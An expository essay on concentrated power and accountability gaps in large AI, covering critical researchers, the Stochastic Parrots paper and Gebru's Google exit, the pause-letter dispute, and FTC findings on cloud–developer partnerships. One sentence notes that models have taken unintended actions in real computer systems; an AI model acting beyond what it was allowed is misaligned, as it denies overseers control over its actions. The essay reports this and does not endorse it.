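# Concentration of power and accountability as harms from large AI systems

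## What critical researchers mean by concentrated power, accountability and harm

Large AI systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, cost so much to build that only a few companies build the most capable ones. Many other companies, public agencies and individuals use them. Researchers disagree about which of these systems' harms matter most. Some put catastrophic risk first, meaning mass death, societal collapse, a permanent loss of human control or harm on a similar scale. Others study AI as a product of corporate, state and social power, and judge it by its effects on the people subject to it. These critical researchers, among them the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, hold that the main harms come from the people and companies that build and deploy the systems. They object to concentration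 of power, meaning that a few firms gain control over things that others need or must obey. They also object to an accountability gap, meaning that when the systems do damage, often nobody can make those firms explain it, repair it or face consequences.

### The researchers and their institutions

Bender works in computational linguistics, which uses computers to study human language. Gebru comes from fairness research, which tests whether algorithms treat some groups of people worse than others. Both co-wrote the 2021 "Stochastic Parrots" paper on the risks of ever larger language models. Legal scholars added questions about liability and privacy, and sociologists and political economists asked who finances AI and who profits from it.

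Two institutes connect much of this work. The LittleSis entry *AI Now Institute* lists Whittaker and Kate Crawford as founders of AI Now, which began at New York University in 2017. AI Now has been independent since mid-2022, writes mainly about policy and takes no corporate money. Its leaders advised the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, in 2021. Gebru founded the other institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a year after Google dismissed her, with grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations among others. Both institutes do advocacy as well as research, and foundation grants make them independent of corporate sponsors but not neutral.

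Critical researchers also disagree about remedies. According to DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021), Gebru believes that the harms of AI are preventable if the people who make and deploy it work deliberately and include diverse perspectives. In *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) doubt that this addresses the problem. They argue that consulting affected communities may make a product less biased, but the same financiers and executives still decide where capital goes. Gebru's view leads towards rules on how companies make and test a system, while Vertesi and her co-authors would rather see stronger antitrust enforcement and higher taxes on capital gains.

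### Four kinds of power

Critical researchers use "power" to mean several things, which do not all harm people in the same way. A situation is a harm in itself if it leaves people worse off even when nothing further goes wrong, and only a cause of harm if the damage would come from what it may lead to.

Market power is the most familiar kind of concentrated power. A firm with few rivals can raise prices, lower quality or keep newcomers out. Because it may do none of these things, economists usually treat market power as a cause of harm rather than a harm in itself. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, grants that large firms can mobilise resources and provide reliable services, and that concentration alone does not violate anyone's rights.

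Power over the inputs to AI is harder to see because a customer may be able to choose among a dozen models that all run on the same company's cloud or chips. Control of inputs also affects who can check the industry's claims. A university without enough compute, the processing power that models need, cannot reproduce a leading developer's results. Whittaker has written that the big companies "make the water in which AI research swims". This dependence is an inconvenience for a researcher who has another supplier, but a researcher who has none has already lost something, because she cannot study some questions whatever the supplier intends.

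A company can also have power over what people see and know. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) call the abuse of this power epistemic capture and collect evidence of it from the press. In one analysis of 1,000 articles about AI, journalists quoted corporate speakers most often, and none of the 25 most quoted sources came from civil society. In another analysis, of the New York Times, 67% of quotations came from commercial technology companies and 6% from civil society. These counts don't measure what readers come to believe. Still, there is a good case that this kind of power is a harm in itself, because people who lack the facts cannot tell whether anyone is wronging them.

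The last kind is power over decisions about individuals, such as who gets a job, a loan, bail or a benefit. The AI Now Institute, in *Artificial Power* (2025), writes that AI is mostly "used on us, not by us". People assessed by such a tool often do not know that it exists, and cannot contest the result if they do. A person who cannot learn the reasons for a decision about her has a grievance even if the decision was correct. AI Now similarly says that its objections to the industry as a whole hold whether or not the technology works. This argument has become more important as models have improved, because better models weaken the complaint that AI fails but not the complaint about power.

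Philosophers in the republican tradition use the word "domination" for the harm that all four kinds can do before anything goes wrong. People are dominated when they live at the discretion of someone who could interfere with them at will, even if that person is kind. Few would call the existence of courts, tax offices and water companies a harm, although they also hold great power over people who cannot go elsewhere. The usual explanation is that these bodies have to explain themselves to somebody. Under Marciniak's test, which fits this explanation, private power endangers rights most when a service is important for taking part in economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and no effective review exists. The first two conditions concern power and the last two concern accountability. On this reading, concentration becomes a harm in itself, rather than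 only a cause of harm, when accountability fails, so the critical researchers' complaints about power and accountability form a single argument.

Whether concentration is itself a harm or only a cause of harm matters to a regulator because it affects when the law has to act. The law can wait to punish damage that concentration causes, but if concentration is already a harm, the law has to act on the structure of the industry beforehand, for example by making it easy to change suppliers or by paying for public computing capacity.

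### What accountability requires

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England required property holders to render a count of what they possessed. Citizens now expect the authorities to give account to them. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union, Mark Bovens complained that the term had become a catch-all for good intentions. He proposed a narrow definition that an observer can check, in which accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

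Bovens treats the possibility of consequences as essential to accountability, because without it someone is only supplying information. The consequences need not be formal penalties. In many countries an ombudsman cannot fine anyone but still obtains redress, because a parliament or the press may act on the findings.

The definition also excludes transparency and consultation, which are often treated as forms of accountability. A developer that publishes a long safety report has informed the public, but the report does not give any particular body the right to question the developer. Consultation does not qualify because it gathers views before a decision, and accountability concerns what the actor has already done.

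Eleven years before Bovens, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum asked why so few people take responsibility when computers do harm. She drew on the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of blame, in which a person is to blame for a harm if she caused it and was at fault in doing so. Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability. With *many hands*, so many people contribute to a system that nobody can say who caused the harm. *Bugs* hide the fault, because programmers present errors as a natural hazard of software. With *the computer as scapegoat*, people blame a machine that cannot bear blame and overlook the humans behind it. Under *ownership without liability*, software companies claim strong property rights in their products but use their licences to disclaim responsibility for what the products do, so a company can avoid answering for a harm even when everyone knows it is at fault.

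Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, applied the four barriers to machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022). They concluded that machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, raises all four.

### A wrong benefit refusal

An invented example helps show where the barriers arise. Ana, a part-time cleaner, applies to her city for housing benefit. The city's software reads her payslips, mistakes a single payment of back wages for her normal monthly income, and recommends refusing her application. A caseworker with a long queue accepts the recommendation, and Ana falls behind on her rent.

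Several firms contributed to that recommendation, forming what researchers call an AI supply chain. A chip maker and a cloud company provided compute. A developer trained a general-purpose model, one suited to many tasks, on web text and on examples that contract workers had labelled. A software vendor adapted the model to read financial documents and sold the product to the city. Both the vendor and the city are deployers, because the vendor used the model in a product and the city used it in a decision.

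The problem of many hands arises mainly when the model passes from the developer to the vendor. The developer built it for general use and never tested it on payslips, while the vendor tested it on payslips but never saw the training data. Either could have prevented the error, and each can blame the other. Cooper and colleagues observe that using a ready-made model adds to the number of hands, because a long chain of people built it. They add that tracing the harm is a technical problem engineers can solve, so claiming that nobody can know the cause is a poor excuse.

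The problem of "bugs" arises with the vendor. Suppose its tests showed the software reading 97% of payslips correctly. In ordinary software a wrong answer is a departure from the design, but here the vendor promised a 3% error rate, and Ana's case falls within it. Cooper and colleagues give the example of an imagined tumour detector that is 94% accurate, whose makers can treat every missed tumour as an expected one. But a person decided that this error rate was good enough, and someone has to be able to ask that person why.

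The city makes the computer a scapegoat. Its letter tells Ana that "the system" found her income too high, as though the city had not chosen the system and acted on its result. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Blame can also fall on the nearest human. The city may reprimand the caseworker, who had two minutes and no way to check the result, much as manufacturers of partly automated cars have blamed drivers for crashes.

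The contracts allow ownership without liability. The developer's terms either forbid using its system in decisions about benefits or disclaim responsibility for that use, and the vendor treats its test results as a trade secret. Ana has no contract with either of them.

Ana can appeal to a benefits tribunal, which can question the city and overturn the refusal. That satisfies every element of Bovens's definition. But the tribunal cannot summon the vendor or the developer, and its ruling corrects only her file, so the software will keep misreading back pay. The accountability gap in this case therefore lies with the vendor and the developer rather than the city. One remedy that Cooper and colleagues favour is strict liability, a duty to compensate without proof of fault, placed on whoever is best able to prevent the harm. In Ana's case that is probably the vendor, which knew that its product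 would read payslips. Strict liability would get her compensation, but the vendor could pay it without explaining what went wrong.

### How the two harms feed each other

Critical researchers think that concentrated firms are especially good at keeping such gaps open. A firm that refuses outside auditors on grounds of trade secrecy keeps control of any evidence that it was at fault. A large company can also afford to litigate for years, unlike someone in Ana's position. The gaps in turn help these firms stay dominant, because a firm that never pays for the damage its product does can sell more cheaply than a careful rival.

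Large firms can also influence the rules that govern them. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its regulator or the rules to its own benefit. The economist George Stigler, who formalised the theory, held that as a rule "regulation is acquired by the industry". *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives three reasons AI is prone to capture: the technology changes fast, companies know far more about it than officials do, and a few companies hold most of the industry's resources.

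The extent of capture remains uncertain. Birhane and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms, from lobbying to hiring former officials, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They state that they did not try to measure the extent of capture, and a count of press reports could not do so because reporters write about influence when they suspect it. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* draws on interviews with 17 experts on AI policy, of whom 15 named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence and 13 named advocacy. The interviews provide informed opinions about how companies exert influence but do not show how often they succeed.

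Vertesi and colleagues go further and count safety and regulation among the "decoys" of AI, topics that give an illusion of accountability while the firms' network of money and infrastructure grows. Their example is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in 2023 asked the US Senate for an agency to license AI developers. Licensing could have shut out smaller competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, but the theory is hard to test. If companies benefit both from escaping regulation and from being regulated, almost any outcome would seem to confirm it. It is more useful to ask who drafted a particular rule, whom it burdens and whether anyone can enforce it.

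Concentration can arguably also help accountability. A large firm is easy to find and rich enough to pay damages, and a single company that owned every link of Ana's chain could not have blamed another. Breaking up such a company might reduce its market power but worsen the problem of many hands. Because remedies for concentrated power and weak accountability can conflict, each case has to be examined separately to establish who holds the power, who suffers the harm, who must answer to whom, and what consequences can follow. If nobody has to answer, the law needs a forum with the right to summon the firm. If a firm already answers but faces no consequences, another forum would add little, and the law instead needs fines, liability or the power to withdraw a system.

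## The Stochastic Parrots authors and the letter calling for a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training more powerful models for six months. Its first footnote cited Bender and Gebru's 2021 "Stochastic Parrots" paper as evidence of the danger. The authors objected within days. They thought the institute was asking people to worry about imaginary machines instead of companies. Their short reply builds on the 2021 paper and argues explicitly against putting catastrophic risk first.

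### What the 2021 paper argued

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) defines a language model as a system that learns to predict text from the text around it. Such models were growing fast, from 340 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in Google's BERT in 2019 to 1.57 trillion in its Switch-C in 2021. The authors reviewed existing findings about large models and asked whether the benefits of this growth outweighed its harms. They ran no experiments themselves.

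"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" cited an earlier study which estimated that one training procedure, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. The same study estimated that a very small gain in English-to-German translation, 0.1 on a standard quality score, cost $150,000 in computing. Bender and her co-authors were most concerned with who bears the harm. They asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, to suffer the environmental effects of English models when nobody was building similar ones for their language, Dhivehi. More efficient training would reduce emissions but would not resolve that unfairness. High computing costs also keep poorer research groups out of the field, which connects the environmental argument to the concentration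 of power.

The second concern in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was training data. The paper introduced the term "documentation debt" for when a developer's dataset is undocumented and has become too large to document afterwards. This matters for accountability because a court or an auditor can't question a company about material the company has never examined. When outside researchers examined the data behind GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, they found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from forums that Reddit had banned. OpenAI did not make the data for its successor, GPT-3, openly available. Bender and colleagues proposed that developers budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much text as they can document. This rule is demanding because the cost of careful record-keeping, rather than the supply of text, would determine the size of a dataset.

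A bigger dataset is not necessarily more representative. OpenAI built GPT-2's dataset from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Harassment drives some groups off the large sites, and automated collection tends to miss the smaller ones they move to. Filtering can then remove more of what they write. The developers of one widely used dataset discarded every page containing any of about 400 listed words, most of them about sex, which removed pornography but also pages where gay and transgender people write about themselves. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also describes "value-lock", in which a model keeps the language of the years its data came from until someone pays to retrain it, even as social movements change how people talk about race or sexual harassment.

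The title refers to the paper's best-known claim. Language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings, but a text model's training data contains only the forms. Bender and colleagues concluded that such a model strings words together according to probability "without any reference to meaning", like a parrot with an element of chance. Readers supply the meaning themselves and are easily misled. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them", a fluent mistranslation that gave readers no sign of the error.

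"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argues that synthetic text can enter a conversation with nobody accountable for it, whereas a person who writes something false can be asked to justify it. This would be a problem even if the model understood every word.

### Gebru's departure from Google

Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, another co-author, led Google's Ethical AI team. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, reconstructed the events for the magazine Wired. In November 2020 Megan Kacholia, a Google executive, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. Gebru's manager read her a list of objections but had orders not to send it to her. Gebru offered to remove her name if Google disclosed who had reviewed the paper and how, and made future reviews more transparent. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave after a transition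 period. She also emailed an internal mailing list, accusing Google of silencing marginalised people and telling colleagues that their work on diversity documents made no difference. Kacholia refused the offer and ended Gebru's employment at once, citing the email to the mailing list.

Google says Gebru resigned. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, gave the company's account in an email, which Platformer published with Gebru's in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Dean wrote that the paper's authors had allowed one day for a review that takes two weeks, and that they had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru says Google fired her. She said she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it and had sent a draft to more than 30 researchers, and that nobody would tell her who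 objected. She blamed racism and sexism as well as censorship.

Both descriptions of Gebru's exit have some basis, because she named conditions for leaving and Google chose the date. Dean's explanation for rejecting the paper is harder to accept in full. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher quoted in MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), said reviewers had checked his papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of the literature review. The conference accepted the paper. Simonite could not establish who had decided to stop it or why. Some employees suspected commercial motives, because language models were becoming part of Google's search engine. Others suspected a turf battle with rival ethics teams. Gebru had also clashed with managers for years over the treatment of women and Black staff.

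Critical researchers read the episode as an exercise of corporate power. In *Timnit Gebru's Exit From Google Exposes a Crisis in AI*, Alex Hanna and Meredith Whittaker compared AI companies with tobacco and oil companies, which shaped public understanding of the science about their own products. In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), Whittaker traced AI companies' influence over research to their control of data and compute. A later complaint by Nicholas Carlini, another Google researcher, supports their view. He said company lawyers had edited a paper on language models, playing down the problems and removing references to Google's technology.

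However, Google had approved dozens of papers by the same team, and its attempt to stop the Stochastic Parrots paper made that paper famous. The company evidently had power over its employees' work but much less over what the field could read. Google also faced consequences. The conference dropped it as a sponsor, nine members of Congress wrote to its chief executive, and Dean apologised for a lack of sensitivity. But no outside body had the right to make Google explain its decision, and Bovens's definition of accountability puts explanation before consequences. As remedies, Hanna and Whittaker proposed a union for technology workers, legal protection for whistle-blowers, and a tax on the companies to pay for research outside them.

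### The pause letter and the reply

More than 27,000 people had signed the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) by early May 2023, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Elon Musk. The signatories asked all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused. They argued that a pause was needed because companies were racing to build "ever more powerful digital minds" that nobody could reliably control.

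The institute released the letter on 28 March, and the reply followed three days later. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) wrote that the signatories had addressed none of the harm AI was already doing. They named three kinds of harm: companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale, synthetic media spread and reproduce oppression, and power gathers in a few hands, which worsens inequality. They attributed the neglect to longtermism, the view that decisions now should give very heavy weight to humanity's long-run future, and called it a dangerous ideology. They wrote that accountability "properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders".

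The two groups nonetheless asked for many of the same things.

| Subject | The letter's signatories | The Stochastic Parrots authors |
|---|---|---|
| Training of more powerful models | A pause of at least six months | No request |
| Synthetic media | Watermarks and records of origin | Clear labelling at all times |
| Openness | Audits by independent experts | Disclosure of training data and model designs |
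| Damage | Liability for harm that AI causes | Builders answer for their products' outputs |
| Work | Institutions to cope with economic disruption | Rules against exploitative labour practices |
| Who decides | New regulators, not "unelected tech leaders" | The people whom AI affects most should have a say |

The letter touches on two of the three harms it was accused of ignoring. Its signatories warned of machine-made propaganda and objected to leaving decisions about AI to company leaders, but they proposed nothing for data workers or the people whose work companies had taken. The two groups disagreed mostly about what should come first and why.

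### The reply as an argument

Set out in steps, the authors' reply runs as follows.

1. The harms of AI come from what people and companies do when they build and deploy it.
2. Talk of powerful digital minds treats the software as the agent, which hides the people who should answer for the harm.
3. Such talk also draws attention away from the harm that companies are doing now.
4. The powerful minds are imaginary, so nobody loses anything by ignoring them.
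5. Regulators should therefore deal with companies' present practices and leave powerful minds aside.

All three harms that the authors list do come from the acts of companies, which set data workers' pay and decide to release image generators. But the same is true of the harms that the signatories feared. If a future model caused a catastrophe, a company would have trained and deployed it. Tracing harm to companies shows whom the law should regulate, but it gives no reason to prioritize present harms over future ones.

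*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating software as if it were human, gives some support to the worry about misplaced agency. It warns that organisations may overstate how independent their systems are and so obscure the human decisions behind them. A company that describes its model as beyond anyone's understanding also gives itself an excuse, much like the barrier to accountability that Nissenbaum called "bugs".

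Someone can believe that a machine acts unpredictably and still hold its maker responsible, just as dog owners in many places must pay for bites they did not intend. Every demand in the pause letter, including the one for liability, falls on a company or a government, so the signatories did not shift responsibility onto software. Calling a system unpredictable could help its maker avoid responsibility mainly where liability depends on whether the company could have foreseen the damage. Strict liability, which Cooper and colleagues favour, removes most of that danger.

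### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harm

The third step is a factual claim, and researchers have tested part of it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

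Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. If talk of catastrophe distracts people, those who read the catastrophic headlines should rate immediate harms lower than the control group. For each measure, the table gives the difference between the two groups in the first study that used it and in the June study, which repeated all three.

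| Rating of immediate harms | First measurement | June study |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (scale of 1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact (scale of 1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Only the 0.18 rise in February remains statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The 0.42 fall in perceived impact fits the distraction argument, but it narrowly missed significance (an adjusted p-value of 0.051, where the usual limit is 0.05) and did not reappear in the larger June study. The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, so participants had evidently absorbed them. Every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

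This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make members of the public care less about present harm. Some people who worry about catastrophe draw a broader conclusion. The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". But a participant can rate two risks at nine, while a legislature that spends a month on a bill about frontier models cannot spend that month on a bill about data workers, and a foundation can give away each dollar only once. Five headlines in one survey are also a poor substitute for years of news coverage, and the experiments did not include lobbyists, who may prefer that legislators discuss the distant future.

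One could test the institutional claim by counting hearings, bills, staff and grants before and after concern about catastrophe rose. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis that divides the distraction argument into premises much like those above, finds that attention to immediate harms has not fallen and has in some cases grown alongside talk of catastrophe. This is evidence against a simple version of the claim, but attention to present harms might have grown faster without that talk, and a comparison over time cannot easily settle whether it would have.

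Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not kept people mobilised, but that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, campaigners against catastrophic risk have a practical reason to talk about present harm.

### Whether powerful AI is imaginary

In 2021 Bender and colleagues wrote that the language models of the day did not actually understand language, and asked whether rising test scores were leading researchers "down the garden path". In 2023 they and their co-signers called powerful digital minds imaginary. Bender has kept to this view. According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, she said in a later lecture that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared using one to using a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy.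 She also holds that the term "AI", as companies use it, does not refer to a coherent set of technologies, according to the UW Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026).

Language models' results in 2026 contradict the claim about chance. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) reports that models have begun to refute long-standing conjectures and solve long-open problems for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Luck cannot explain these results. If a proof has 200 steps and a model has an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, the chance that the whole proof is right is 0.9 multiplied by itself 200 times, which is less than one in a billion. The models also cannot have copied solutions to problems that nobody had solved. Models have also taken actions in real computer systems that their developers did not intend, as a later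 section describes.

Defenders of the 2021 paper can answer that its claim was about meaning, not performance. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* takes a similar position, arguing that the critique is wrong on some readings and still valid on others. If understanding requires a link between words and things outside language, a system that learns from text alone lacks understanding by definition, even if it can prove theorems. The blogger segyges, in *Polly wants a better argument*, replies that the argument fails even for text-only models, and that people use it to dismiss all language models, including those that meet its authors' own standard for a link to the world. This dispute matters little to a regulator, because a model that can find a flaw in a bank's software is dangerous to the bank whether or not it understands language.

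The phrase "powerful digital minds" is accurate about the systems' power, but whether they are minds remains a philosophical question that their skill at mathematics does not answer. Their power also doesn't mean that a catastrophe is likely, because that depends on what the systems do, who controls them and how well safeguards work. But regulators can no longer justify ignoring powerful systems by saying that none exist.

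Several of the authors' conclusions fail with it. Regulators can no longer set powerful systems aside without consequence, so the fourth step and the second half of the conclusion fail. "Stochastic Parrots" also suggested in 2021 that work on ever larger models might be a dead end. That turned out to be a poor technical forecast, although researchers who worked on those models still had less time for neglected languages and smaller datasets.

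The case for the rules the authors asked for does not depend on the models being weak. A worker who reads violent text all day to make a chatbot safer suffers the same injury however capable the chatbot is, and an artist has the same complaint about a company that took her pictures. Disclosure of training data becomes more useful as models improve, because more people rely on them. More convincing synthetic text also deceives more readers. Bender's recent advice to regulators, in an interview with Gulan (2026), does not depend on what models can do either. She recommends protecting privacy, the environment and workers' right to organise, and finding ways to verify authentic media. The complaint about concentrated power also applies however capable the models are, as AI Now has argued.

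### What the signatories answered

The institute responded on the same day as the authors' statement, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It listed discrimination, misinformation, harm to workers and the concentration of economic power among present harms that deserve work, pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act, and called present and future risks "not mutually exclusive challenges". It conceded that it might be wrong about how soon AI would match people at most tasks. In *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, told Reuters that citing a paper meant only that its authors supported the sentence in question, not the whole letter. Mitchell was not persuaded, saying that the letter advanced priorities that benefited the institute's supporters and that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege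 that some of us don't have".

Some signatories went further and held that attention to one danger helps with others. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), which the signatory Roman Yampolskiy co-wrote, asserts that revealing one danger always raises awareness of similar ones. Hoes and Gilardi's results support this claim little more than they support the distraction argument, because they found a rise in concern about immediate harms in February, but in June the rise was too small to be significant.

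The philosopher Huw Price, who also signed, asked in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) why people should not care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) describe such connections in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, which the institute cited. They argue that AI already in use, or soon to be, could make existing threats to humanity worse. Shiri Dori-Hacohen told Reuters that AI need not reach human-level intelligence to worsen threats such as climate change and nuclear war. But she objected to the institute's use of her work because she thought other serious risks were getting too little attention.

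These answers show that a person can consistently worry about both kinds of harm, but not that the signatories' main demand would have helped with both. The institute explained that the pause would not affect systems already on the market. Existing chatbots, the data behind them and the contracts of the people who labelled that data would have stayed the same for the six months. Any help for people harmed by existing products had to come from the letter's other demands, such as audits, liability and watermarks, for which the signatories set no deadline.

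## Cloud companies and model developers: who controls what large models need

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their Stochastic Parrots co-authors counted the concentration of power in a few hands among the harms of AI, but neither they nor the signatories of the pause letter proposed changing who owns the chips and data centres that models run on. The AI Now Institute treats that ownership as the central problem. Its researchers argue that a few firms control what large models need, and can therefore set terms for everyone who builds on the models or is affected by them.

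### AI Now's argument

Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who lead AI Now, published *2023 Landscape: Confronting Tech Power* in April 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They thought AI would strengthen the established companies, because those companies already had the compute, data, capital and distribution that large models require. At the time, new companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Stability AI and Inflection AI seemed ready to disrupt them.

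Compute comes from data centres that cost billions of dollars, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google own most of the capacity that others can rent. Data come partly from search engines and social networks, whose owners can collect what people write there. Capital lets a company lose money on a product for years. Distribution gives a company a ready audience. Google put AI answers on its search page and Microsoft put a chatbot into its office software, while a newcomer has to win each customer separately. These advantages accumulate. Marciniak describes a cycle in which compute produces better models, better models attract customers, and the customers' payments finance more data centres.

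AI Now traces the field's need for so much data and computing power to around 2012, when it became clear that existing algorithms improved greatly with more of both. Technology companies had plenty of both, and they hired the people who knew how to use them. On this account, the preference for ever bigger models is partly a choice that suited the richest companies, and a different line of research might have needed fewer resources.

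AI Now's 2025 report *Artificial Power* no longer listed Stability AI and Inflection AI among the leading developers. It listed Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI (backed by Microsoft) and Anthropic (backed by Amazon and Google). Its chapter on the market is titled "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose". A cloud company collects rent from whichever developer succeeds, and it still owns the data centres if AI disappoints.

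### Three partnerships under examination

Outsiders could check little of this while the contracts between cloud companies and developers were secret. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission ordered five companies to answer questions about three partnerships, using a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Its staff published the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). By then Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. To protect trade secrets, the staff often wrote only that "at least one" partnership contained a particular term, so readers cannot always tell which companies agreed to it.

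All three cloud companies had a financial interest in their partners' success. Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft had a right to up to a reported $92 billion of OpenAI's profits. The cloud companies also received part of the revenue from their partners' models. Internal documents showed that some of the five companies had considered that a cloud company might buy its partner outright.

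Cloud companies' rights of control over developers varied more. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and for over three years one person sat on both companies' boards. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider since 2019. At least one developer had to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good as those it sold directly, so it could not sell a new model directly before offering it there.

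Spending commitments sent much of the investors' money back to them. Anthropic promised to buy at least $4 billion of cloud services from Amazon and at least $3 billion from Google. FTC staff called this circular spending. A cloud company that invests $4 billion and receives $4 billion in orders risks less than the announcement suggests, because it recovers the money as revenue, minus the cost of providing the service, and keeps the shares. One cloud company wrote in an internal document that if its partner ran out of funds, it could rent the equipment to others or use it itself, which is good support for AI Now's "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose".

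The cloud companies also learned a great deal about firms that compete with them. At least one could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends, and at least one planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. In at least one partnership, engineers from one company worked inside the other. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation".

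The developers gained too, through technical help, access to the cloud companies' business customers, and discounts, some of them much larger than the advertised ones. Microsoft built a supercomputer for OpenAI alone, and in 2020 described it as one of the five largest publicly disclosed supercomputers in the world. Firms outside the partnerships may have had less access to computing as a result. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of computing but could not sign long contracts.

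FTC staff worried that cloud companies might favour their partners when computing power is scarce, that contracts and technical differences might stop developers from changing suppliers, and that cloud companies might use confidential information to build rival products. Lina Khan, then head of the agency, repeated these concerns in the FTC press release, warning of "lock-in". Two of the five commissioners objected. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, voted to publish the description of the contracts but told readers to skip the part about possible consequences or read it with "tremendous skepticism". He argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support conclusions about an industry, and that AI might be the most serious challenge yet to the large technology companies' dominance (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*).

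Ferguson was right about the limits of the evidence, which the staff had acknowledged. The study shows what the companies agreed to, but not that the agreements caused any developer to pay more or any start-up to fail.

### The partnerships after Anthropic's listing

Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their agreement in April 2026. Under the new terms, described in OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, OpenAI can serve customers through any cloud, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology, which runs to 2032, is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a total cap. Quartz (2026) reported that the share is 20%. Microsoft also kept a 27% stake in OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*.

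Microsoft has come to depend on OpenAI too. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reported from Microsoft's accounts that OpenAI brought the company $10 billion in the three months to the end of September 2026, which was about 11% of its revenue and more than it made from Xbox. Microsoft cannot easily threaten to cut off a customer that brings in so much of its revenue.

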